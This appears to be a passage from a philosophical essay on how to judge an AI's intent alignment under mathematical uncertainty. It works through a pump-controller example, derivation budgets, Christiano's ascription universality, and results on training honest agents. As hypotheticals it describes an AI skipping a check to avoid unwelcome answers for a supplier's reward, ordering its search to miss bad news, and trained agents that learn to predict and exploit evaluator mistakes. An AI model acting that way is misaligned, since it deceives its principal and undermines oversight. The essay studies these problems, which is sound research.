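A reasonable-agent standard can also give an agent as little guidance as the objective "ought" gave the rescuers. Mason describes an example by Holly Smith in which a doctor, Harry, has three treatments to choose from. Any of them might cure the patient, but the worst possible result is losing the use of a foot with the first, the left hand with the second, and the right hand with the third, each worse than the one before. Harry doesn't know any of the probabilities. A colleague who does tells him only that the first treatment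 doesn't have the best prospects. Harry now knows that the treatment with the mildest worst case is wrong by the reasonable-agent standard, but not which treatment is right.

An assessor could also judge the choice and the credences separately. Elga and Rayo note that even someone who thinks certain starting credences are irrational might want a theory of which decisions are rational given those credences. Likewise, an assessor could report that an AI did what it thought best for its principal, but that its credences were terrible. This keeps ability out of the definition of intent alignment, but the principal would need both reports before trusting the AI with a pump.

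Some careless AIs count as misaligned under the credence standard alone, because deciding whether to check is also a choice. Suppose again that the AI can get a reliable answer about φ by giving up 1 unit of value. At a credence of 0.97, checking is worth 0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × 50 − 1 = 97.5, while installing X at once is worth 70, so an AI that skips the check is misaligned by its own credences. But for an AI that is certain of φ, checking is worth 99 and installing X at once is worth 100. The more extreme an AI's unfounded confidence is, the less reason it has to check, and the weaker the case for calling it misaligned under the credence standard.

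### Statements that the axioms leave open

The truth standard also has a problem with statements that the AI's axioms neither prove nor refute. φ is not one of these, because a long enough run of the program settles it. But suppose that the pump has to run forever, and that the program searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) and overflows if it finds a proof of a contradiction. Let ψ be the statement "this program never overflows." By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove ψ if PA is consistent. If the axioms of PA are true, it can't refute ψ either.

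If PA can neither prove nor disprove ψ, then ψ must be true. This is because if the program ever overflowed, a record of the run up to that point would amount to a proof that ψ was false. But an AI that reasons only from PA may not be able to tell that PA can't decide ψ, so it can't use this argument to establish ψ.

The truth standard judges an AI by what its evidence implies, which could mean at least three things. With the same payoffs as before and a credence of 0.9 in ψ, they lead to different choices:

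| Meaning of "what the evidence implies" | Does it settle ψ? | Aligned choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever follows from the evidence and the AI's axioms | No | Y |
| Whatever is true of the natural numbers, given the evidence | Yes | X |
| Whatever ideal reasoning could establish from the evidence | Probably | Probably X |

If only the consequences of the AI's axioms count, ψ is as open as next summer's weather. The axioms don't give it a probability, because coherent credences can assign an open statement any value between 0 and 1. The truth standard then has to use the AI's own credence, however absurd. The verdict also depends on which axioms the AI has. If its designers replaced PA with the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is consistent, X would become the aligned choice, even though the AI's motives, the pump and the text of the program hadn't changed.

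Using truth about the natural numbers avoids both problems, but it gives up the main reason for treating mathematical ignorance differently from empirical ignorance. The AI no longer has everything it needs to settle ψ, since no amount of reasoning from its axioms would establish it. This approach also doesn't extend easily to all of mathematics. The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, can't be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of set theory, and philosophers disagree about whether it has a truth value.

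The third meaning is closest to a proposal by David Chalmers that Smithies discusses. Chalmers holds that an agent should be certain of whatever ideal reasoning could conclusively establish without observation. Smithies is sympathetic, because logic in the narrow sense leaves out arithmetic, and it would be odd if rationality required certainty about logic but not about arithmetic. An ideal reasoner might well accept that PA is consistent because its axioms are plainly true of the natural numbers. But nobody knows how far such reasoning could go, so for many open statements an assessor couldn't say what the truth standard requires.

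Designers of real pumps can mostly ignore this problem, because PA can settle any statement about what a known program does in a fixed number of steps. The problem is harder to avoid when a goal refers to a process with no time limit, such as the simulated reflection in Christiano's 2012 proposal.

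## Should the agent be judged by what its own prover could derive?

Suppose the supplier of Controller X again offers the pump AI extra computing power for installing X. On Monday the AI has a credence of 0.97 in φ and a tool that could settle whether φ is true in a few seconds. Using the tool would reduce the value to the principal by 1. The AI doesn't use it because the answer might be unwelcome. On Tuesday the tool is gone and the AI has to choose between X and Y. X has an expected value of 70 and Y is worth 50, so it installs X. But φ is false, and the pump fails.

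By the credence standard, installing X on Tuesday was aligned, but skipping the check on Monday was misaligned, given the AI's own credences. An assessor who doesn't know about the tool won't notice this misalignment. If the AI had first talked itself into near-certainty about φ, skipping the check would also have counted as aligned.

People do this as well. In an 1877 essay, the philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who had doubts about an old ship. He talked himself out of his doubts instead of paying for an overhaul, and sincerely believed the ship was safe when it sailed. It sank. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

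Under the truth standard, the AI is at fault for installing X, but so would be an AI that needed a thousand years of computing to settle φ. The derivation standard can separate these cases because it limits how much reasoning an AI is expected to do.

### Stored beliefs and derivable ones

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actively holds, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that would have to be true if the explicit ones were. In Levesque's logic, an agent can explicitly believe p and "if p, then q" without explicitly believing q. The pump AI explicitly believes the program's text and the machine's rules, and these imply φ or its negation, whichever is true. The truth standard judges the agent by its implicit beliefs, while the derivation standard requires a set of beliefs between the explicit and the implicit.

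Gutsche (2026), in *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, gives an everyday example of the gap. Someone pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves all prices, spends only €100 a year on purchases, and concludes that the subscription saves money. Without it, the same purchases would have cost €200, so the discount saves €100 a year, but the fee is €120. The person loses €20 a year and could work this out with a little arithmetic.

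Gutsche represents an agent as a set of explicit beliefs and a function that returns everything the agent can infer from them. The function can be incomplete or even wrong, so an agent can have contradictory beliefs without believing everything. Gutsche shows that the usual possible-worlds models of belief correspond exactly to agents with complete deductive abilities. An assessor who starts from one of those models therefore excludes the agents that the derivation standard is meant for.

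Judging other agents by a complete model can lead to absurd results. In *Belief and Incompleteness*, Konolige imagines two advanced AI agents about to play chess. One asks whether the other knows the rules, and it does. The first argues that the second must therefore know whether White can force a win, because chess is a finite game and the rules determine the answer. The second agrees on reflection, and they decide there is no reason to play. Each has assumed that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, although no foreseeable computer could search the whole game.

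Konolige's deduction model, as Gutsche describes it, gives an agent some base beliefs and a set of sound inference rules that may be too weak to reach every consequence. The agent believes whatever it can derive with those rules. This suits a student who has never learned a certain rule, but the chess players already have every rule they need. They could eventually settle whether White can force a win by applying the rules of chess to one position after another. They lack the time to do so, so a model of them also has to limit the number of steps in a derivation.

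In 1994 Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi put such limits into a theory of algorithmic knowledge. Each agent has a procedure that takes a statement and the agent's current information, and returns "yes," "no" or "don't know." The agent algorithmically knows the statement if the procedure returns "yes." If a chess player's procedure searches for a minute and gives up, the player doesn't algorithmically know whether White can force a win. If we count the tool as part of its procedure, the pump AI algorithmically knows on Monday that φ is false. This is true even if the AI never runs it, because the definition depends only on the answer the procedure would return.

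### What an AI would list

We also need to decide which procedure counts as the AI's own. Alexander's *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* defines an AI's knowledge by its output, without looking inside the machine. The definition covers statements of arithmetic, including those that use an extra symbol for "I know that." An AI knows such a statement if it would eventually list it when commanded to enumerate all the statements of this kind that it knows.

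This isn't circular, because the AI's answer depends on its own understanding of the word "know," not on our definition. Alexander compares it to defining "blurple" as whichever color Alice would pick if Bob showed her a red card and a blue card and asked for the blurple one. Alice has never heard the definition, so her choice can't depend on it.

A simpler definition would ask the AI whether it knows φ and require a yes or a no. Alexander shows that this works badly. Suppose the AI never says yes to a falsehood, accepts every axiom of Peano arithmetic (PA), and accepts φ whenever it accepts both ψ and "if ψ, then φ." It would then accept every theorem of PA, so, as in the chain argument, requiring the AI to take every obvious step requires a great deal. PA proves that a program halts whenever it does, so the AI's answers would tell us whether any given program halts, and no machine can do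 this for every program. An AI that never says yes to a falsehood must therefore fail to accept some axiom or make some one-step inference.

The list avoids the problem because it has no deadline. If an idealized AI lists the theorems of PA forever, every theorem appears eventually, so the AI "knows" φ however long the proof is. But there may be no way to tell that a missing statement will never appear. To judge a choice the AI has to make on Tuesday, we have to stop the list by then, and what is on it depends on the order in which the AI derives theorems.

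Alexander also assumes that the AI obeys commands. An AI that avoids unwelcome results might leave them off the list, so the definition assumes some of the good behavior that an alignment assessor wants to test.

### The budgeted definition

To state the derivation standard precisely, fix the agent's prover, including its axioms, its rules and its method of search. Give it the agent's evidence and the questions that the choice depends on. Let D_k be the set of statements it derives in k steps, counting the steps it spends on dead ends. The agent is aligned if its action a maximizes

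E[U_a | D_k],

which is the principal's expected utility under the agent's credences after we add every statement in D_k.

Suppose that φ is true, that its proof has 1,000,000 steps, and for now that the prover makes no wrong turns. The AI starts with a credence of 0.9 in φ, as before:

| Budget k | Is φ in D_k? | Credence in φ after adding D_k | Value of X | Value of Y | Aligned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
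| 100,000 | No | 0.9 | 0 | 50 | Y |
| 10,000,000 | Yes | 1 | 100 | 50 | X |

A prover can also derive something relevant without proving or refuting φ. Suppose instead that φ is false because the program overflows late in its run. The AI's credence in an overflow is 0.1, with 0.06 for the first half of the run and 0.04 for the second. Within 100,000 steps, the prover derives that there is no overflow in the first half. This raises the credence in φ to 0.9/0.94, or about 0.957, which makes X worth about 57. So the aligned choice is Y with no budget, X with a budget of 100,000, and Y again once the budget is large enough for the prover to find the overflow. If the prover is sound, a bigger budget only adds true statements, but it can still change the aligned choice from the better pump to the worse one.

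Budgets are also hard to fit into the logics. Gutsche requires that applying an agent's inference function a second time adds nothing. But if a prover can start each run from the results of the last, ten runs of 100,000 steps reach a proof of φ that one run doesn't. An assessor has to know whether yesterday's results carry over to today. Gutsche also requires that extra premises never reduce what an agent can infer, but a real search can run out of steps working through them. If the engineers give the AI fifty manuals for unrelated pumps, its prover may use up the budget on the manuals. The AI is then excused for missing something it would have found if it had known less. Gutsche says one could replace these functions with arbitrary ones, which a budgeted prover seems to need.

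The derivation standard also causes a problem when the AI decides whether to run its prover. If φ is in D_k, an AI that is unsure of φ and sensibly runs its prover counts as misaligned, as it did under the truth standard. The simplest repair is to apply the derivation standard only to the final choice between X and Y, and to judge the decision to run the prover by the AI's credences.

With that repair, the AI that left its tool unused fails the standard, because the tool would have put "φ is false" into D_k, and X would then have been worth −900. But an honest AI that forgot about the tool fails too. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh, 2007) repeats an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, 47 of 93 Princeton students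 and 164 of 293 Michigan students answered wrongly. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Checking this takes a few seconds, yet nobody supposes that the students skipped the check to avoid learning the right answer.

An assistant who made this mistake while shopping for a principal would be careless, but still trying to do what the principal wanted. The derivation standard therefore tests diligence, which Christiano's definition deliberately leaves out. The standard can still help expose a bad motive if the AI runs its checks whenever it expects the results to favor the supplier and skips them otherwise, since ordinary carelessness would not match the supplier's interests so closely.

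### What "could" leaves open

What an AI's prover "could" derive depends on several choices, most obviously how much time or thinking we allow it. We might allow the time the AI had before Tuesday, but an AI could then excuse itself by starting late. We might instead allow as much thinking as the decision warranted, but that depends on how likely the thinking was to succeed, which an assessor and an AI may disagree about.

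Reported costs of successful proofs are a poor guide to what a prover can derive on a given budget. Willison (2026), a software developer, notes that OpenAI reported solving ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. If it solved one problem in twenty, a $2,000 budget typically produced no proof.

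Finding a proof can also be much harder than following one. If a prover has ten possible moves at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, and a short proof may be among them. So D_k has to count the steps spent on dead ends. In the pump example, a budget of 10,000,000 steps is enough to find the proof of 1,000,000 steps only if the prover wastes, on average, no more than nine steps for each useful one.

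The order of the search matters for the same reason. Two AIs could have the same axioms, rules and budget, but one could search the second half of the pump's run first and find the overflow at once, while the other starts with the first half and runs out of time. If the standard uses each AI's own search order, it excuses an AI that has arranged to search for bad news last and so doesn't find it, which the standard was supposed to prevent.

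The definition deals with part of this by giving the prover the questions that the choice depends on. But someone has to select those questions, and the AI may never have thought of them. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example about William III of England, who had no concept of nuclear war. If someone had shown him the formula "England can avoid nuclear war, or it can't," he might well have seen that it had to be true, but he was in no position to begin the reasoning that leads to it. Likewise, if someone asks about frost, an AI might prove within seconds that a valve will fail in it, but the AI might never raise the question itself. This doesn't excuse the AI that leaves its tool unused on Monday, because that AI already has the question in mind.

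What a language model could derive depends on what its prompt says and how many copies of it run, so the question is hard to separate from the search. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude was at first skeptical of one of its own mathematical results and arrived at it after some encouraging prompts. OpenAI released the prompt behind one of its proofs, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was there to get the model to make an effort. The prompt also had the model divide the work among as many as 64 agents. We can't allow every possible prompt, because a prompt could contain the whole proof. Results also vary between runs. If a model proves φ in 7 runs out of 100, it isn't clear whether it "could" have known φ on the one occasion that mattered.

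Parikh objects that the difficulty of proving a statement depends on the axioms. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom, and its proof in that system is one line long. If it is false, a finite calculation with a single even number refutes it. Parikh concludes that computational complexity can explain why an agent fails to answer an infinite family of questions, but not why it is ignorant of a single statement. The derivation standard avoids this objection by holding the agent's own axioms and search fixed. But designers could then make an AI easier to excuse by giving it a weaker prover.

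This standard has the advantage that an assessor can apply it with a known amount of computation. If the prover is a fixed program, the assessor can run it for k steps and see what it derives, whereas the truth standard may require an answer that nobody can find.

However, the run will often leave the question open. In October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, yet its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Those problems were unusually hard, but the pump AI also encounters programs that it can only test. For these, the derivation standard falls back on the AI's credences and has the same weaknesses as they do. An AI that is certain of φ because the program's text has an odd number of characters still passes if its prover cannot settle φ.

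### Trusting the prover

The budgeted definition gives every statement in D_k a probability of 1, as if the prover never made mistakes. The prover can't show that it is sound, because it would have to prove, for every statement φ, that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, which also leads to the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ" only when it can prove φ. Levine points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is a contradiction.

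Suppose the pump AI leaves the decision to a copy of its prover, with instructions to install X if it derives φ. To be certain beforehand that this is safe, the AI must prove that if the copy derives φ, φ is true. If the copy can search without limit, the AI can prove this only if it can also prove φ, in which case it doesn't need the copy. Limiting the copy to k steps helps in principle, because the AI can go through all k steps and see what the copy derives, but that takes at least as much work as running the copy.

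Alexander describes a related result about idealized machines. Under suitable assumptions, such a machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. If it knew both, it could conclude that a particular program, namely itself, never lists a contradiction, and Gödel's theorem rules out that kind of self-knowledge.

An AI can still learn from experience to trust its prover, much as a logical inductor comes to trust PA. But that trust is a credence that can fall, as the pump AI's should have when its engineers reported the memory fault. The budgeted definition sets the credence in φ to 1 and requires the AI to install X despite the report.

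It would be better to add the statement "the prover derived φ" than φ itself, and let the AI's credences determine how much that statement supports φ. The AI would then install X after an ordinary proof and Y after the engineers' report. This seems right, but a willfully ignorant AI could convince itself that its prover is unreliable and use that as a new excuse to disregard anything the prover derives.

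### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A discovery in October 2026 provides a real case for testing the standards. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r." Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ attempts. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It says that, for some fixed c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). Computer scientists used it to show that many other problems are hard, such as finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network.

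On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false. Its algorithm runs in time 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. For any constant c > 0, this exponent is below cn once n is large enough. Anthropic then released its own refutation. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens (word fragments) and no human input.

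Suppose that in late September a foundation asked an AI assistant to choose between two research projects. One would catalog problems that are hard if ETH is true, and is worth $1 million to the foundation if ETH is true and nothing if it is false. The other would look for a faster kind of algorithm for 3-SAT, and is worth $5 million if ETH is false and nothing if it is true. The assistant has a credence of 0.95 in ETH, so the catalog has an expected value of $950,000 and the search $250,000. The assistant chooses the catalog.

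The assistant was aligned by the credence standard, and a well-informed person could have had the same credence. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) said of a stronger version of ETH that nobody could be completely confident in it, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove it soon. But the support for such conjectures was thin. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes from two years earlier on why people believed two similar conjectures. The main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, which the notes describe as worth noting but not mathematical evidence. Sutherland suggests that experts and students might spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so a long record of failure may partly reflect a lack of attempts.

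By the truth standard, the assistant was misaligned, because the refutation follows from axioms it had all along. The same standard implies that anyone who has made a similar choice for a principal since 1999 was also misaligned, which is a strange conclusion about the motives of a whole profession.

The derivation standard's verdict depends on the assistant's prover and its budget:

| Assistant's prover | Budget | Aligned choice |
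|---|---|---|
| The Claude model that found the algorithm | 5 million tokens | Probably the catalog |
| The same model | 20 million tokens | The search for an algorithm, if the model would have succeeded in September too |
| A weaker model | 20 million tokens | Unknown without running it |

In September, nobody could have filled in the second row without running the model. The 14 million tokens is also the count from a successful attempt, and a second attempt might have needed far more.

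Whether the assistant should have tried to settle the question first depends on its credences. Suppose output tokens cost $50 per million, so a search of that size costs $700. If ETH is false and the search succeeds, the foundation gets $5 million instead of nothing. At a 1% chance of success if ETH is false, the search is worth 0.05 × 0.01 × $5 million = $2,500, and the assistant should run it. At a 0.1% chance, it is worth $250, and the assistant should fund the catalog without searching first. An AI that underestimates its own prover can therefore skip a worthwhile search and still be aligned by the credence standard. This may be a common mistake, since Anthropic suggests that Claude's skepticism about its own result came partly from what it had learned in training about the limitations of AI models. However, an assistant that makes this mistake is misjudging its ability, whereas the pump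 AI on Monday was avoiding an answer.

Simpler refutations soon followed. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later. If we measured the budget by the length of the shortest known proof, each simplification would make the September assistant look more negligent, even though the assistant had not changed. A prover may be far from able to find a simple refutation that it could check.

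The refutation hardly matters yet for most practical purposes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Suppose that in September another assistant had advised a factory not to wait for a faster 3-SAT algorithm before planning its shifts, and had given ETH as the reason. The reason was false, but the advice was good, at least as far as this algorithm is concerned. The advice passes the credence standard, and it also passes the truth standard if no other algorithm would have been worth the wait. It could fail the derivation standard at a budget just large enough to refute ETH, because the refutation alone might make waiting look worthwhile. It could then pass again at a slightly larger budget that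 also covers Szeider's calculation.

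## How can an outsider tell what an AI believes about a computation?

The pump example assumes the AI has a credence of 0.9 in φ, but anyone assessing a real system would have to find out the AI's credence. The credence standard always uses it, and the derivation standard uses it only when the prover doesn't settle a question. The assessor's estimate also has to be fairly precise, because the AI should install Controller Y if its credence is 0.94 and Controller X if it is 0.96.

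### Reading beliefs off a program

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano describes several ways to ascribe beliefs to a computation. The simplest is to ask it. If someone asks a system whether there are infinitely many twin primes and it answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", we can take that as its belief. This works only if the system understands the question and answers honestly.

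Another way is to assume that the computation is trying to achieve something and look for beliefs that would explain its choices. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may show that it expects a certain line of play to favor Black. But if we assume that it is trying to play like a human, the same moves show what it expects humans to do. One commenter objects that, in general, outputs can't determine beliefs for the same reason they can't determine preferences. The observer has to make an assumption about how rational the system is, and the inferred beliefs depend heavily on that assumption.

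The same problem arises with the pump AI. If it installs Y, it might be loyal to the principal and have a credence of 0.9 in φ. Or it might have a credence of 0.97, which makes X worth 70 to the principal. It might still install Y because Y's supplier offers it a favor that it values at 30, making Y worth 80 to it in total. Both AIs make the same choice, but only the first is aligned by the credence standard.

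Christiano's third way is to ask how a program's output would change if a fact were different. If program C outputs 1 when given the number 113327, but would have output 0 if 113327 had been composite, we could say that C knows 113327 is prime. But 113327 is prime, so it could not have been composite. Asking what C would have output in that case is a counterpossible question, like asking what an agent would get by taking a bill that it provably won't take. Christiano isn't sure that the idea can be made precise.

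One could try replacing the impossible case with real composite numbers of about the same size. Suppose C outputs 1 for any number that isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and 0 otherwise. It then outputs 0 for about 84% of the composite numbers near 113327, so it "probably would have" output 0 if 113327 had been composite. This suggests C believes 113327 is probably prime. But only about 38% of the nearby numbers for which C outputs 1 are prime, because primes are rare at that size. And if we compare only with composites that have no factor below 10, C outputs 1 for all of them, so its output is no evidence that 113327 is prime. As with Kosoy's estimators, the answer depends on which numbers we choose for comparison.

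Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a system, rather than looking for one correct set. A system that answers differently in Spanish and English can have two sets of beliefs, and part of a program can have beliefs of its own. The main restriction is that we must not do the hard work ourselves when we ascribe beliefs. If we credited the pump AI with every consequence of the program's text, for example, we would be proving φ and giving the AI credit for it.

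### A judge that knows everything the AI knows

If an overseer is better informed than the AI under every reasonable account of what the AI believes, it may not matter which account is right. To define "better informed," Christiano compares two reasoners from a third viewpoint. He doesn't require the better-informed reasoner to be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact can make some estimates worse.

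Let E¹ and E² be the expectations of the two reasoners, and let E be the expectations of whoever is comparing them. E¹ dominates E² from the viewpoint of E if

E[X | Φ] = E[E¹[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two reasoners' expectations. Roughly, a nice property is one that someone could confirm by checking finitely many of those expectations to a finite precision. The equation says that whatever E learns about what the two reasoners expect, E's expectation of X is the same as its expectation of E¹'s estimate. If E learns that E¹ expects 0.6 and E² expects 0.97, E therefore expects 0.6.

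For example, suppose that the principal is comparing a judge, E¹, with the pump AI, E². She imagines 1,000 controllers like X, and considers two scenarios for how many of them are safe:

| Judge's credence that it is safe | AI's credence | Controllers | Safe in scenario 1 | Safe in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 500 | 495 | 495 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 200 | 198 | 198 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 100 | 60 | 97 |
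| 0.60 | 0.80 | 200 | 120 | 83 |

In scenario 1, the judge's credence matches the fraction of safe controllers in every row, so the AI's credence adds no further information. If the principal learns only that the AI's credence is 0.97, she expects 555 of the 600 controllers, or 92.5%, to be safe. The judge's average credence for those 600 is also 92.5%. The equation holds for this quantity, though a full check would cover every other quantity too.

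In scenario 2, the judge is still perfectly calibrated, since 180 of the 300 controllers to which it gives a credence of 0.60 are safe. But when the judge's credence is 0.60 and the AI's is 0.97, the controller is safe 97% of the time. The AI noticed something that the judge missed, so the judge does not dominate the AI.

No single judge can dominate every program, because some programs will always be more sophisticated than the judge. Christiano therefore lets the judge's resources grow with the program it oversees, ideally needing only slightly more than the program itself. A family of judges is "ascription universal" if, for every program, the corresponding judge dominates all the beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to it. One candidate is a debate in which AI systems argue in front of a human, perhaps with access to the program's internals. The hardest cases are programs that find a prediction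 method that works although nobody can explain why. The judge then has to learn from the method's track record how far to trust it. In 2019 Christiano thought that no practical candidate would be ascription universal without further ideas.

Such a judge could replace the three standards if we called an AI aligned when its action is the best one by the judge's expectations. This would catch an AI that installed X while knowing that φ was false, wherever in the program that knowledge was. It would also help with absurd credences, because dominance depends on how the reasoners are described as well as on their credences. If one AI reaches a credence of 0.97 by careful testing and another reaches it by counting the characters in the program's text, the principal can trust only the first.

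The judge's expectations combine what the AI knew with what the judge worked out for itself. For one of the 100 controllers in scenario 1 where the AI's credence is 0.97 and the judge's is 0.60, the AI installs X, but the judge would have installed Y. The AI may have done its best for the principal and been overconfident, but it was misaligned by the judge's expectations. Judging the AI this way applies the derivation standard again, with a slightly larger budget than the AI had. The judge is more useful as an overseer, since it can block the installation without deciding whether the AI meant well.

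### Whose viewpoint should count?

Dominance is relative to E, and a judge can dominate from E's viewpoint only if it knows everything E knows. Christiano points out that a debate he judges might be universal from his own viewpoint, but a debate Alice judges can be universal from his viewpoint only if he thinks she knows everything he does. A commenter notes that the equation fails trivially if E has just thought of a random number, because no judge could know it.

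The commenter suggests requiring only that further facts about the two reasoners make no difference once E knows the judge's expectation of X. Christiano replies that this doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the principal knows that she bought pump 1, while the judge knows that pump 1 works and pump 0 doesn't, but not which one she bought. The judge's credence that her pump works is 0.5. If she learns only that, and knows nothing else about the pumps, her credence is also 0.5. If she then learns that the judge is certain that pump 1 works, she becomes certain that her pump works. This further fact about the judge makes a difference, but only because the judge didn't know which pump she had bought.

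The choice of E matters even more for mathematics. If E is logically omniscient and φ is true, E's credence in φ is 1 whatever it learns about the reasoners. A judge can then dominate only if its credence in φ is also 1, as under the truth standard. If E is instead the AI's own viewpoint, an AI that is certain of φ for an absurd reason will accept only judges it expects to share its certainty, as under the credence standard.

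The principal's viewpoint is the natural choice when she has to decide whether to rely on the AI. But her credences about mathematics are also incoherent, so her conditional expectations may not make sense. People with different beliefs may also reject her verdict. In Christiano's example, Google's engineers may believe that their AI serves its users well, while a user disagrees. Christiano hopes that a better definition will refer to justified belief instead of a particular viewpoint, but notes that philosophers have long studied justified belief without making enough progress for this purpose.

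### Training an AI to report its beliefs

Asking the AI would be enough if developers could train it to answer honestly. In the terms of Friedl and colleagues, the answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y, and honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations)

for every other possible value y′, where Pr_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. For example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but not truthful. A referee who ignores a correct call because he wrongly believes that the linesmen took bribes is also honest but not truthful.

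An honest answer in this sense is only a best guess. An honest pump AI will say that φ is true whether its credence is 0.9 or 0.97, although it should install Y in the first case and X in the second. Developers can reward accurate credences with a proper scoring rule, such as a penalty of (q − t)², where q is the stated credence and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The expected penalty is lowest when q is the agent's real credence. But Friedl and colleagues note that using these rules requires knowing the true outcome, and for φ that means running the program for N steps or finding a proof.

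Their main theorem is that no training method that depends only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An evaluator rewards the agent for giving the answer that the evaluator thinks is most likely. During training, the evaluator is always right.
2. An agent that aims to give its own best guess can earn the maximum reward. So can an agent that aims to predict what the evaluator will think.
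3. Outside training, the evaluator makes mistakes, for instance about code with flaws too subtle for a human engineer to notice. The two agents give different answers there.
4. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce either one.

The theorem shows that training *may* produce the second agent, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent. Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for evaluators that make predictable mistakes during training. Under some technical conditions, every agent that performs optimally in training with such an evaluator is dishonest.

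AI systems that grade mathematical proofs already make mistakes that look predictable. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a problem that asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement that was false in one direction. DeepSeek-V3 deducted a quarter of the marks from a solution that refuted the statement, even though it acknowledged that the solver understood the mathematics better than the problem's author. On another false statement, nearly every frontier AI judge gave 0.9 out of 1 to "proofs" that relied on invented algebra. A model trained on such grades would score higher by claiming to prove whatever the question asked for, so its answers would be poor evidence of what it believed.

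All this assumes that agents make optimal use of their models. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable agent with enough information are exactly the truthful ones. Without the assumption, the definition of honesty would have to specify how long the agent has thought, because its best guess about φ might change with more thought.

The impossibility argument would probably still hold for an agent with limited computing power, since it can also learn to predict an evaluator. But limited computing power might break the tie in step 4. If it takes a thousand steps to check a piece of code and a million to predict what an engineer would say about it, a training method that penalized long computations would favor the honest agent. For difficult code, checking could take more steps than predicting the engineer. A limited agent might also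 be unable to predict some of the evaluator's mistakes that an ideal agent could. Friedl and colleagues say that agents may still have an incentive to be honest if the evaluator's mistakes are noise, so some limited agents might be honest where an ideal agent would exploit the evaluator.

### When to defer to an agent with different beliefs

A principal who has to decide whether to let the AI choose may not need to know exactly what it believes. As a formula, the total trust that Herrmann and colleagues require for delegating every decision is

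E_P[X | the agent's expectation of X is at least t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and threshold t, where E_P is the principal's expectation. They cite a 2021 proof by Kevin Dorst and colleagues that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary if the agent shares the principal's values.

In their example, the principal thinks states a and b are equally likely. She knows the agent will have a credence of 0.8 in a if a is the true state, and 0.9 in b if b is. A correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth -1. If she guesses herself, she expects 0. The agent always guesses correctly, so she expects 1 if she lets it decide.

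In scenario 1, the principal can't fully trust the pump AI, because she expects only 92.5% of the controllers to be safe when its credence is 0.97. If she lets it choose, it will install X at 600 of the 1,000 sites, where X is worth 25 on average, and Y at the other 400. The overall average is then 35, whereas installing Y everywhere would average 50. If she lets the judge choose, it will install X at 700 sites, where X is worth 90 on average, and Y at the other 300, for an overall average of 78.

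A principal needs total trust in an agent only if she wants to delegate every possible decision to it. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of an agent whose credence in rain is always 0.6 or 0.4. The principal thinks the agent is underconfident. She is certain that it will rain if the agent's credence is 0.6 and that it won't if the credence is 0.4. She should let the agent decide whether to accept a bet on rain at any given price, because it will never do worse than she would with her own credence of 0.5. But she wouldn't adopt the agent's credence as her own. If she learned that it was 0.6, she would want to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and the agent would refuse that bet.

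Similarly, the principal can let the AI choose controllers if more than 95% of the new ones it installs are safe and at most 95% of the ones it rejects would have been safe. She can estimate these rates from the AI's record without attributing any degree of belief to the AI. The rates are enough for her to decide whether to delegate, but she can't tell from them whether the AI is trying to serve her.

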